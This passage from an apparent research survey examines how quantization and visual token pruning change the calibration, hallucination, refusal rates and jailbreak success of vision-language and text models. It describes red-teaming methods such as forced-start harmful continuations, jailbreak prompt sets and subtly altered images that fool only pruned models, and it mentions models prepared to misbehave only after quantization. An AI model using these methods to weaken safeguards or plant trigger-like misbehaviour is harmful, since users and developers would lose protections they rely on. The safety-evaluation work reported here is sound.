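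A more accurate method can be less well calibrated. FastV with 192 tokens was slightly more accurate than random selection with 64 (81.4% against 79.5%), but its calibration error was higher (10.9 points against 7.1). The benefit of good token selection also depends on the task. On GQA, a set of open-ended questions about images, no method with 64 tokens was as well calibrated as the full model.

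Adjusting all confidence values by one fitted factor reduced FastV's calibration error to 4.1 points, but it can't change the order in which the model ranks its answers by confidence. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the full model is more confident in the right one 80% of the time. FastV is more confident in the right one 67% of the time, with or without the adjustment.

This ranking matters when a system uses confidence to decide what to do next. The researchers built one that answers with 64 tokens first and tries again with all 576 if confidence is low. They measured how many input tokens it needed to differ from the full model's answers on POPE at most 2% of the time. With a pruning method that spreads tokens across the image, it needed 36% of the full model's input tokens. With FastV it needed 105%, which is more than the full model uses without pruning.

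Quantization also affects how often a model can answer safely. Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, let two models decline questions when their confidence was low. They measured coverage at 1% risk, the share of questions a model can answer while getting at most 1% of those answers wrong. They quantized the models to 4 bits with HQQ, which needs no example data, and with MBQ, which adjusts the rounding using 128 images with text. All figures are percentages.

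| Version | Accuracy | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B, full | 79.3 | 23.6 |
| Idefics3-8B, HQQ | 77.2 | 16.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, MBQ | 78.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, full | 83.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, HQQ | 82.2 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MBQ | 82.5 | 41.1 |

With MBQ, Idefics3 lost only 1.2 points of accuracy but almost a quarter of its coverage. It could safely answer 180 of 1,000 questions instead of 236. Coverage at such a low risk depends on a few confident mistakes, so it magnifies small changes, but an operator who relies on the model to abstain would notice the difference. Rounding to 8 bits changed neither measure much. At 3 bits with HQQ, Idefics3 still answered 64.0% of questions correctly, but its coverage fell to 0.1%.

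Kurz and colleagues recovered much of the lost coverage with a Selector, a small network trained to predict whether an answer is correct. It raised the coverage of Idefics3 quantized with MBQ to 32.9%, above the 23.6% that the full model reached without a Selector. The Selector also raised the full model's coverage to 36.3%. In relative terms, quantization reduced coverage by 9% when both models used the Selector, compared with 24% when neither did.

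Lower precision sometimes improves calibration. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) quantized ten CLIP-type models, which match images with captions but don't write text. With 8-bit weights and activations, calibration improved in nearly 40% of 20,160 evaluations, and accuracy also improved in 8.5%. Rounding a finished model usually harmed calibration, especially when the researchers rounded both the text and image encoders, but further training at low precision reduced the average calibration error by 5%.

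Bouguerra and colleagues rescaled the quantized models' scores, which reduced their calibration error to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the original models. They did not rescale the original models' scores, so this comparison doesn't show that quantization itself caused the improvement.

Rounding also made the CLIP-type models rely more on misleading background cues, measured by the relative drop in accuracy when an animal appears in an unusual setting. Simple rounding to 8 bits increased this drop by 2.6 points, and 4-bit weights increased it by 12.5. A vision-language model that relied on background like this might report objects that are typical of a scene but absent from the picture, though none of these studies tested that link.

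### Changed answers behind a steady score

*Silent Hazards of Token Reduction in Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often LLaVA-1.5 with visual token pruning gave the same answer as the full model. With PruMerge+, the pruned model kept over 95% of the original accuracy on the GQA and VQAv2 question sets, but only about 80% of its answers matched the full model's. In some cases agreement fell to about 69%. Agreement was higher with VisionZip, at about 85% on GQA and 87% on VQAv2.

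Some mismatches are not new errors. These answers are short free text, so a change from "couch" to "sofa" counts as a disagreement, as does replacing one wrong answer with another. Yes-or-no questions avoid this ambiguity because every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On POPE, *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* found that pruning LLaVA-1.5-7B to 64 tokens changed 5% to 7% of the answers with the best methods and 21% with FastV. In GHOST-Q, rounding Idefics3 to 4 bits changed 4.5% of the answers. The models differ, but heavy pruning seems to change answers at least as often as 4-bit rounding does.

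Sun and colleagues link these changes to disruption inside the model. They measured how strongly each layer's activations concentrate in a few main directions, then summed the changes in concentration that pruning caused across layers. The larger the total change, the fewer answers matched, with a correlation of −0.98 on GQA and −0.91 on VQAv2. Their own pruning method, which keeps the tokens that contribute most to the main directions, raised agreement on GQA to about 89% while cutting computation by roughly 60% to 70%.

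### Hallucination compared with capability and refusal

Hallucination under pruning mostly gets worse when the model loses its general ability to use images. In *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, the methods that kept the most accuracy on GQA also tended to keep the most on POPE. With 64 tokens, FastV lost 10.4 points on GQA and 15.9 on POPE, while CDPruner lost 3.5 on GQA and gained 1.0 on POPE.

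Some capability tests can hide this connection. On ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed within 1.4 points of its original accuracy with every pruning method, including FastV. But the model answered 58.9% of these questions correctly without the image and 63.8% with it, so the test can barely detect damaged vision. An operator who checked capability with ScienceQA would conclude that FastV worsens only hallucination, although GQA shows that the damage is general.

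Refusal follows a different pattern. The best comparison combines two studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wang and colleagues measured attack success with 144 tokens under random pruning and under FasterVLM, which ranks tokens by the attention they receive within the image. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* tested nearly the same two pruning rules with 128 tokens. The table shows changes from the full model in percentage points.

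| Rule | Attack success | POPE accuracy | GQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within the image | +9.2 | −2.5 | −4.1 |
| Random selection | −1.3 | −3.4 | −3.8 |

The two rules lowered POPE and GQA scores about equally, but only the first made the model easier to jailbreak. A hallucination test would not have shown this difference, so it can't replace a refusal test.

Refusal also changed more than hallucination in Qwen2.5-VL. Gu and colleagues found that FastV lowered scores by 3.1 points on MMStar and 5.8 on POPE, while refusals fell by 19 points on one jailbreak set and rose by 21 on another. The drop in refusals may be partly due to a fault in how FastV was adapted, but PDrop and VTW produced similar changes.

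The comparison is much weaker for 4-bit weights. The largest significant loss on a hallucination test in GHOST-Q was 1.24 points, while LLaVA-1.6-13B lost 5.1 points of genuine refusal in the tests by Elluru and colleagues. The refusal loss could be due to chance, and it comes from a different model. A fair comparison would give the three GHOST-Q models a jailbreak test with a few thousand prompts and count the changed replies in the same way.

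## Surveys and a causal experiment on quantized text models

All the models in this section take only text as input. They are relevant because most vision-language models use a text model to generate the reply. Mistral-7B, for example, appears in two of the surveys below and is the language model in one version of LLaVA-NeXT. Most of the evidence on quantization and refusal also comes from text-only studies, since the only before-and-after refusal test of a 4-bit vision-language model is small.

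Surveys of quantized text models differ on how much refusal changes, and sometimes on whether it rises or falls. An experiment from November 2026 suggests that they differ because each quantized version of a model has its own pattern of rounding error, and two versions with equally large errors can behave differently.

### Fewer refusals behind steady quality scores

Developers often check the quality of a quantized model's ordinary replies first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether good quality scores justify skipping the safety test. The study covers six models with between one and about seven billion weights. It includes 51 combinations of model and number format, of which six are uncompressed or lightly compressed baselines and 45 are quantized versions.

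Most of the quantized versions use GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp. The number in each GGUF format's name is the approximate number of bits per weight, so Q4_K_M uses four to five bits and Q2_K uses two to three. The other 11 versions use AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Both methods use sample text to guide quantization. Before rounding, AWQ rescales the weights to protect those that multiply large inputs. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for each rounding error.

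Kadadekar measured quality partly with BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference answer. A version counted as a "hidden danger" if refusal fell by at least ten points while quality improved or stayed within two points of the baseline. Nine versions met this definition.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
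| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine versions that met the definition are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The other two are among the 34 GGUF versions, and both use formats with lower precision than Q4_K_M. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B failed more obviously, losing quality along with refusal, so a quality check would have caught them.

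The smaller losses depend on how Kadadekar measured refusal. The study used a rule that looks for refusal phrases and a judge model, gemma3:12b. Under the judge, no Q3_K_S version's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points. The 13.6-point loss in the table must therefore come from the phrase rule, and it would not have counted as a hidden danger under the judge. For Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, the two measures differed by 65 points. The largest losses also appear under the judge, with changes of up to 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels.

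The software may explain part of the gap between formats. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in llama.cpp but the AWQ and GPTQ versions in two other programs. If the programs inserted different system prompts or speaker markers, quality and refusal could change for reasons unrelated to rounding. The gains of more than eight points in BERTScore make this plausible, because rounding errors alone should rarely improve a model so much. Running the unquantized models in all three programs would show whether the software affects the results.

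### Why the link between quality and refusal changes sign

A drop in quality was not a reliable warning that refusal had also dropped. Kadadekar calculated the correlation between each quality measure and each safety measure separately for every model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. BERTScore and refusal, for instance, rose and fell together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three.

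In Llama-3.2-1B, the versions that lost the most refusals also had the largest gains in quality, which produces a negative correlation between refusals and quality. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AWQ and GPTQ versions lost both refusals and quality, which produces a positive one. A single correlation across all the models would average these opposite patterns and describe neither. Kadadekar calls this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups.

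The 36 splits don't establish that model families respond differently. Each correlation uses only a handful of versions, and quality barely changed in many of them, so its sign can be close to random. If six models each had a random sign, all six would agree only once in 32 tries, and about 35 of the 36 pairings would split by chance. Still, the study found no dependable relationship for a developer to use, and the large losses in the table are a more direct reason not to rely on quality scores.

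### A screen based on refusal wording

Kadadekar also looked for a cheaper warning sign in the wording of refusals. A full model often declines with the same few openings. Versions that refused less also tended to use more varied openings and write longer refusals. The screen measures four changes from the baseline: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals spread across openings, and the average length of a refusal. It combines them into a score

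R = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Each d is the size of one change, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study, and each weight w is proportional to how strongly that change correlated with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. The share of its most common opening had fallen by 34 percentage points, and its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average.

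The screen put 23 of the 45 quantized versions in the low-risk group. The other 22 included all nine hidden dangers and a tenth version that narrowly missed the definition. The result stayed the same when Kadadekar excluded each version from the data used to calculate the weights and scaling for its own score, but the four features and the cutoff still came from the same data.

The simpler rule of testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K version would have done almost as well, flagging 23 versions and also catching all ten. Like the screen, that rule benefits from hindsight, but it requires no replies from the models. The screen requires the developer to collect refusals from both the full and the quantized model, and a developer who has those replies could simply count how many harmful requests each model declined. Kadadekar presents the screen as a way to decide which versions need a full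 safety test, not as proof that the others are safe, and recommends recalibrating it for other models and judges.

Internal measurements were less useful. The refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts received 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of the versions that still refused.

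### Surveys that mix rounding with retraining

Some quantization methods also retrain the model, which makes lost refusals harder to attribute to rounding. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on two models. AWQ only rounds. AQLM fine-tunes the model after compressing it, LLM-QAT trains it while simulating the rounding, and QLoRA trains small additional matrices on top of a quantized model. The last three need training examples. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had a rate of 0.3% before quantization.

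| Method | 4 bits, harmless examples | 8 bits, harmless examples | 4 bits, harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ (no training) | 17.4 | 10.5 | – |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 15.1 | 71.2 |
| AQLM | 18.5 | 17.1 | 77.4 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 41.7 | 85.3 |

Conversation quality changed far less. The 4-bit versions scored between 6.40 and 6.71 out of ten on MT-Bench, compared with 6.65 for the full model.

Rounding is unlikely to be the main cause for the three methods that involve training. An 8-bit format divides the same range into 255 steps, compared with 15 for a 4-bit format, so its rounding errors are about 17 times smaller. Yet attack success with harmless examples was almost as high at 8 bits as at 4. Fine-tuning is a more likely explanation, because in earlier text-only work, fine-tuning the same model at full precision on ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals. Chen and colleagues'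 harmful sets also had ten examples. Their study has no full-precision model trained on the same examples, which would separate the effects of rounding and fine-tuning.

AWQ does not train the model, so its increase is harder to explain away. But the study's most prominent figure for AWQ, an attack success rate of 42.4%, exaggerates the effect, because the full model already complied with 25.1% of requests under the same attack, which changes how the model samples its words. Across the six sampling settings, the 4-bit version was 4.5 to 17.3 points worse than the full model, and the 8-bit version was 3.4 to 15.9 points worse.

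In a broader survey, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared 66 quantized variants of four models, made with six methods, on four safety benchmarks. Both rounding a finished model and training at low precision could reduce safety, and QLoRA was among the less safe methods. No method was consistently the safest across benchmarks, models and bit widths.

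An earlier version of the survey, limited to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, shows that the safety ranking of quantization methods can reverse between models. At 4 bits, QUIK, which keeps the most important values at higher precision, was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. AWQ was the safest for Mistral but had noticeable weaknesses on Llama. A general loss of capability may explain part of the difference. QUIK lowered Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA, a test of factual questions, from 71.8% to 51.9%, while AWQ lowered it only to 70.8%.

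Kharinaev and colleagues also found that some tests can miss changes in safety behavior. A multiple-choice safety test failed to distinguish the original Llama from a copy whose refusal behavior had been deliberately removed, and 4-bit models scored better on it, on average, than unquantized ones. Recognizing the safe answer in a list is evidently a different skill from declining a harmful request. The 1,067 open-ended questions that the researchers curated separated the models more clearly.

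### Changed labels under an 8-bit version

None of these surveys can show whether a change in refusal comes from the particular rounding error or would follow any disturbance of the same size. Ege Kaya designed the experiment in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* to distinguish these possibilities. Kaya tested three chat models, each with three to four billion weights, using greedy decoding, and wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data.

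The experiment has two settings. In the forced start, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to test whether it continues that reply. The eight tokens come from a copy of the same model with its refusal behavior removed. In the free start, the model receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and begins the reply itself. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, checks whether each reply does what the prompt asked, fully or in part.

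Kaya first measured how much the judge's labels change when no real effect is expected. The null comparison was between the full model and an 8-bit version, which predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well. Running the full model twice gave identical text every time, but between 65% and 93% of the 8-bit version's replies differed from the full model's, and the judge's label changed on up to a tenth of the prompts. The shifts in the table are changes in compliance rate, in percentage points.

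| Model | Forced start, 8 bits: labels changed | Forced start, 8 bits: shift | Forced start, 4 bits: labels changed | Forced start, 4 bits: shift | Free start, 4 bits: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | **+6.2** | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 | **−10.3** |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the two shifts in bold were statistically significant. At 8 bits, changes toward compliance and toward refusal nearly canceled out in every model. Many replies under a forced start are close to the boundary between compliance and refusal, so small errors can flip them in either direction. In Llama at 4 bits, 104 labels changed with no net shift. When Kaya sampled replies at random instead, two runs of the same full model differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama.

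Changed replies alone are therefore not evidence of damage. Any imbalance between the two directions of change must also be larger than in an 8-bit version of the same model. None of the before-and-after refusal tests of vision-language models described earlier included this control.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

The rate at which Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, with 68 prompts changing toward harmful output and 33 changing away from it. With Llama Guard as the classifier, the increase was larger, at 11.0 points.

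Human labels gave a larger increase, 19.4 points. Replies in the experiment stopped after 128 tokens, and many opened with a warning, began to comply and were then cut off. The judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself, while Kaya, the only human labeler, also counted replies that had clearly started to provide it. The human estimate is much less precise, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points. Kaya labeled every pair in which the judge labeled the two replies differently, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge found neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 pairs represents nearly 16 prompts, so changing one label could move the estimate by almost three points. The evidence supports an increase well, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

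Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite effect when it generated its own opening words. The full model complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit version with 34.8%. Responses to 54 prompts switched from compliance to refusal, and responses to 13 switched from refusal to compliance. The 8-bit version's compliance rate was within 1.3 percentage points of the full model's. When Kaya made the replies to the same prompts begin with "Sure, here is", the difference between the 4-bit and full models almost disappeared, so the difference seems to arise in the first words of the reply.

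The 4-bit Llama did not become better at recognizing harm. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5%. This second comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the model became more likely to refuse requests because of their style.

General damage from compression does not explain either shift. Kaya measured how well each compressed model predicted the full model's harmless replies. Of the three models, Llama lost the least predictive ability at 4 bits but had the largest shift under a free start. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit format MXFP4 caused nearly twice as much loss as the standard 4-bit format but left the forced-start rate almost unchanged. The study did not test the models on ordinary tasks, which might have shown a different pattern.

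### Reversing, shuffling and scaling the error

Rounding a model's original weights W to 4 bits adds an error E, so the 4-bit weights are W + E. For example, if a 4-bit format stores the weights −0.12 and 0.03 as −0.10 and 0.00, the errors are +0.02 and −0.03. Kaya built artificial versions of each model that change W by the same amount as rounding does but in a different pattern.

- The reversed version subtracts the error and gives −0.14 and 0.06.
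- A shuffled version keeps the same error values but assigns them to different weights, which gives −0.15 and 0.05.
- A random version replaces the errors with noise of the same overall size.
- Scaled versions add half of the real error or twice the real error.

For small errors, the change in compliance should be roughly the sum of g × E over all weights, where g is how much a small increase in a weight raises compliance. Suppose g is 3 for the first weight and −2 for the second. The real errors then change compliance by 3 × 0.02 + (−2) × (−0.03) = 0.12 in arbitrary units. Reversing their signs gives −0.12, and halving them gives 0.06. Swapping the errors between the two weights gives −0.13, even though their sizes are the same. If this approximation is right, shuffled and random errors should sometimes raise compliance and sometimes lower it, with an average change near zero.

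The results largely match it. The table shows the change in compliance from the full model, in percentage points.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit model | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three random errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
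| Average of the six shuffled and random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The shuffled, random and reversed versions of Qwen2.5-3B don't become more compliant to a similar degree as the real 4-bit model, so the increase is not a response to just any disturbance of this size. The same is true of Llama's shift toward refusal. The reversed versions don't clearly differ from the full models, since both intervals just reach zero, but each clearly differs from the corresponding real 4-bit model. The change also grows steadily as the error is scaled from half to twice its size, which is further evidence that the error itself causes the change.

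An ordinary check might also detect little of the damage from the half-size error in Llama. That error worsened the model's predictions by only 0.005 on the study's scale, an eighth as much as the full error, but compliance still fell by 5.8 points.

The experiment doesn't establish that rounding is more disruptive than random noise. Individual shuffled and random errors moved Llama by as much as 7.3 points down and 6.5 points up, and the intervals for both exclude zero. Kaya ran the full set of controls only on the two cases, out of six, in which the 4-bit model had shifted. Those two real errors were therefore likely to look stronger than typical random ones, even if rounding errors as a group are no different. Llama's three shuffled errors all shifted it in the same direction as the real error, by about half as much on average, so the size and grouping of the errors may matter as well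 as their exact placement.

Kaya cites separate evidence that rounding might be worse than random noise. Razan and Shivam (2026) found that real 4-bit rounding flipped more refusals than random noise in the weights predicted, and that the refusals that flipped were the weakest ones in the full model. Settling the matter would require testing many more random errors and 4-bit versions, including versions that had shown no shift.

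### Why the surveys disagree

Two quantization methods at the same bit width produce different errors, and Kaya's results suggest that these differences are enough to change compliance. On Qwen2.5-3B, AWQ raised compliance by 4.8 points, close to the standard format's 6.2. On Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ had no clear effect, while the standard format lowered compliance by 10.3 points and GPTQ lowered it by 5.2. The Q4_K_M format did not significantly change compliance in either model, although it changed the labels on 15.8% and 11.5% of the prompts. Two surveys that each test one version of a model and attribute the result to "4-bit quantization" can therefore report different effects if they used different quantization software.

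The similarity between two quantization errors only partly predicts how similar their effects on compliance will be. In Llama, the errors from GPTQ and the standard format have a cosine similarity of 0.32. After allowing for GPTQ's slightly larger errors, it should reproduce somewhat under half of the standard format's shift, and the observed shift of 5.2 points is consistent with that. MXFP4's error has a similarity of only 0.07, yet MXFP4 lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points, so part of its effect must come from something the similarity doesn't measure.

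The sharpest disagreement is over Llama-3.2-3B, which both Kadadekar and Kaya tested. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ lowered its refusal rate by more than 20 points, while Kaya found no clear change with AWQ and more refusal with GPTQ. The two studies quantized the model with different software and used different prompts and judges, any of which could explain the disagreement. They agree much better on Q4_K_M, for which Kadadekar's judge recorded changes of no more than 2.7 points across six models. The format's design may explain this stability, but neither study identifies which feature would protect refusal. Its slightly larger number of bits is not enough to explain it, because another format with five bits per weight did change Qwen2.5-3B's behavior.

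The effects in Q-resafe probably have a different cause. If behavior changes in proportion to the rounding error, as in Kaya's experiment, 8-bit rounding should produce only a small fraction of the 4-bit effect. Kaya's 8-bit versions fit this pattern, but those in Q-resafe were often nearly as unsafe as the 4-bit ones. Retraining can explain the results for three of the four methods. A difference in software or prompt format might explain the results for AWQ, but the study doesn't test this.

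A survey that tests dozens of versions and highlights those with the largest losses will also tend to overstate those losses unless it repeats the test on fresh prompts. In a preliminary test on 200 prompts, Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often at 4 bits. On 400 new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction. Llama's drop also shrank, from 14.5 to 10.3 points.

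Developers can't assume that a result for one 4-bit version holds for another, even when both come from the same model. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit version showed a significant shift after correction. Otherwise, Kaya recommends comparing each version directly with its original. The same advice should apply to vision-language models, since their language models are rounded the same way, but nobody appears to have run the reversed and shuffled controls on one.

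### Adding safety to the quantization objective

If errors of the same size can either weaken or preserve refusal, a quantization method could try to choose errors that preserve it. The usual objective can't do this because it doesn't measure refusal. Several repairs add a second term to the objective or correct the weights after quantization.

The method by Wee and colleagues, which pulls the quantized model toward the chat model and away from the base model without safety training, uses the objective

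L = D_top(chat, quantized) − α · D_diff(base, quantized)

D measures how far apart two models' word probabilities are. The first term covers only the chat model's 500 most probable words, and the second only the 500 words whose probabilities training changed most. This restriction matters for stability. With α = 1, a variant that compared the full vocabulary pushed perplexity above 69,000, while the restricted version stayed at 8.4. The method needs no harmful prompts and took 26 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model, compared with 22 for the method it builds on.

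The gain reported for Llama-3.1-8B may be somewhat optimistic. The second term raised SafetyBench accuracy by 2.6 points with the chosen α of 0.75, but by only 0.6 to 1.5 points with the four other values tested. SafetyBench also uses multiple-choice questions, and this kind of test failed to detect a model without refusals in the survey by Kharinaev and colleagues. Wee and colleagues also ran a harmful-request test on Qwen2-7B, and their method did best on both tests.

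Chen and colleagues repair the model after quantization. They give each prompt to the full and the quantized model, then train the quantized model to prefer the full model's reply y⁺ over its own earlier reply y⁻:

L = −log σ(β · [log(q(y⁺) / q₀(y⁺)) − log(q(y⁻) / q₀(y⁻))])

Here q is the model in training, q₀ is the quantized model before the repair, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely and the other less likely, relative to their probabilities under q₀. Training updates only the weights that score highest for safety.

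When the repair could change 60% of the weights, it lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42.2% to 1.8%. The rate fell to only 13.9% with 20% of the weights, but to 1.6% with all of them. Selecting weights therefore saves computation more than it improves safety. Ordinary preference training without selection worked equally well, lowering the rate to between 1.5% and 2.4%, but took three to eight times as long.

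For AWQ, Chen and colleagues instead kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. Attack success stayed within about 1.3 points of the full model's in every sampling setting. Memory use depends on how many weights count as critical. If they used their default of 60%, the model would average about 11 bits per weight and lose much of the benefit of quantization.

A third method uses quantization to restore refusals that the model had already lost. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, started with chat models that had become less safe through fine-tuning. For harmless prompts, their objective preserves the model's activations as usual. For harmful prompts, it pushes the activations toward the side of a boundary where the original chat model placed harmful requests. The penalty for a harmful prompt is

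log(1 + e^(−s))

where s is the activation's position relative to the boundary. An activation clearly on the harmful side, with s = 3, adds only 0.05, while one on the harmless side, with s = −1, adds 1.31. The method adjusts only the scaling and clipping of values during quantization, not each weight separately.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned with various amounts of harmful data, the average rate of harmful replies fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. Choices made during quantization can therefore change refusal substantially with little effect on accuracy, which fits Kaya's finding that the pattern of the error matters. These results are for 8-bit weights and activations, so they don't show that the method would offset the larger errors of 4-bit rounding.

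Other repairs protect or correct selected parts of the model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) protects critical weights and tests the result on harmful prompts in English, Korean and Arabic. Le's *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* proposes moving the quantized weights back into a subspace associated with safety training. Earlier text-only work found that such subspaces also affect ordinary behavior, so this repair needs to be tested for capability as well as safety.

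Researchers have shown that an attacker can also exploit the freedom to choose the rounding error by preparing a model that behaves harmlessly at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

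## Altered images that cause errors only in the compressed model

An attacker can also alter the image instead of the model. Three studies from 2026 slightly altered images in ways that barely affected the full model's answers but caused many errors after visual token pruning. A developer who tested only the full model would miss those errors. The studies scored answers to ordinary questions, such as whether a photograph contains a given object, so they don't show that a pruned model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests.

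### Counting only the failures that compression causes

A pruned model also makes new mistakes on unaltered images, as the hallucination tests showed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?* that the pruning method HiRED turned 5.3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers from right to wrong. A test with altered images has to exclude such errors.

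Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, define a compression-specific failure as an altered image that the full model still answers correctly and the compressed model gets wrong. It counts only if both models were right on the clean image. For a compressed model that keeps K visual tokens, the rate is

rate_K = (1/|S_K|) · Σ_{i ∈ S_K} f_i · (1 − g_i)

S_K is the set of questions that both models answer correctly with the clean image. With the altered image, f_i is 1 if the full model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and g_i is the same for the compressed model. Suppose a test has four images:

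| Image | Clean: full | Clean: compressed | Altered: full | Altered: compressed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | compression-specific failure |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong | failure of the full model |
| C | right | right | right | right | no failure |
| D | right | wrong | right | wrong | excluded |

The compression-specific failure rate is 1 in 3, because D is excluded, as the compressed model got it wrong even before it was altered. The full model's own failure rate is 1 in 4, since it got all four clean images right and the alteration caused an error only on B. Average accuracy on the altered images is 75% for the full model and 25% for the compressed one, but half of that gap comes from D.

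### Failure rates at four levels of pruning

In their September 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 questions each from POPE, MME and TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. They altered each image once, changing no color value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and used the same altered image with four pruning methods. The table shows compression-specific failure rates in percent, averaged over the three datasets.

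| Tokens kept (of 576) | VisionZip | VisPruner | PruMerge | FastV | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 24.1 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| 128 | 14.2 | 11.2 | 29.6 | 10.9 | 16.5 |
| 64 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 35.5 | 20.4 | 24.1 |
| 32 | 26.9 | 23.2 | 38.7 | 26.3 | 28.8 |

Across the 12 combinations of dataset and pruning method, the rate averaged 20.4%, while the full model failed on 6.9% of the questions it had answered correctly on clean images. Testing the pruned model on clean images would not always reveal the problem. With 192 tokens, VisionZip lowered clean accuracy on POPE by 0.3 points, but 7.6% of the eligible questions became compression-specific failures.

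The rate counts only correct answers that became wrong, so it is larger than the drop in overall accuracy. Overall accuracy also reflects questions the model already got wrong and wrong answers that the alteration corrected. On average, it fell by 2.4 points for the full model and by about 11 points for the pruned versions.

In two newer models, the effect was concentrated on TextVQA. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate averaged 38% on TextVQA but only about 8% on POPE and MME, below the full model's failure rates of 10.7% and 12.4%. The TextVQA result has limited practical importance because pruning had already cut accuracy on unaltered images from 88.6% to about 39%, and few operators would deploy such a model. InternVL3.5-8B also had its highest rate on TextVQA, at 24%, compared with 6% to 8% on POPE and MME.

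Images designed to fool the full model are a poor test of the pruned one. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (ICML 2026) attributes this to such images targeting the complete set of tokens, when the pruned model processes only some of them. Li and colleagues tested two earlier kinds of altered image, which fooled the full model about half the time but had compression-specific failure rates of only 5.5% and 5.9%. These rates are low partly because an image that fools the full model can't count as a compression-specific failure. Among images that did not fool the full model, roughly 10% to 12% of the earlier kinds fooled the pruned one, compared with 22% of the new kind.

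### Exchanging kept and dropped tokens

An altered image could cause errors in a pruned model by damaging the information in the tokens or by leading the pruning method to keep the wrong ones. To distinguish these possibilities, Li and colleagues changed which tokens LLaVA-1.5 received but kept the altered image and the number of tokens the same.

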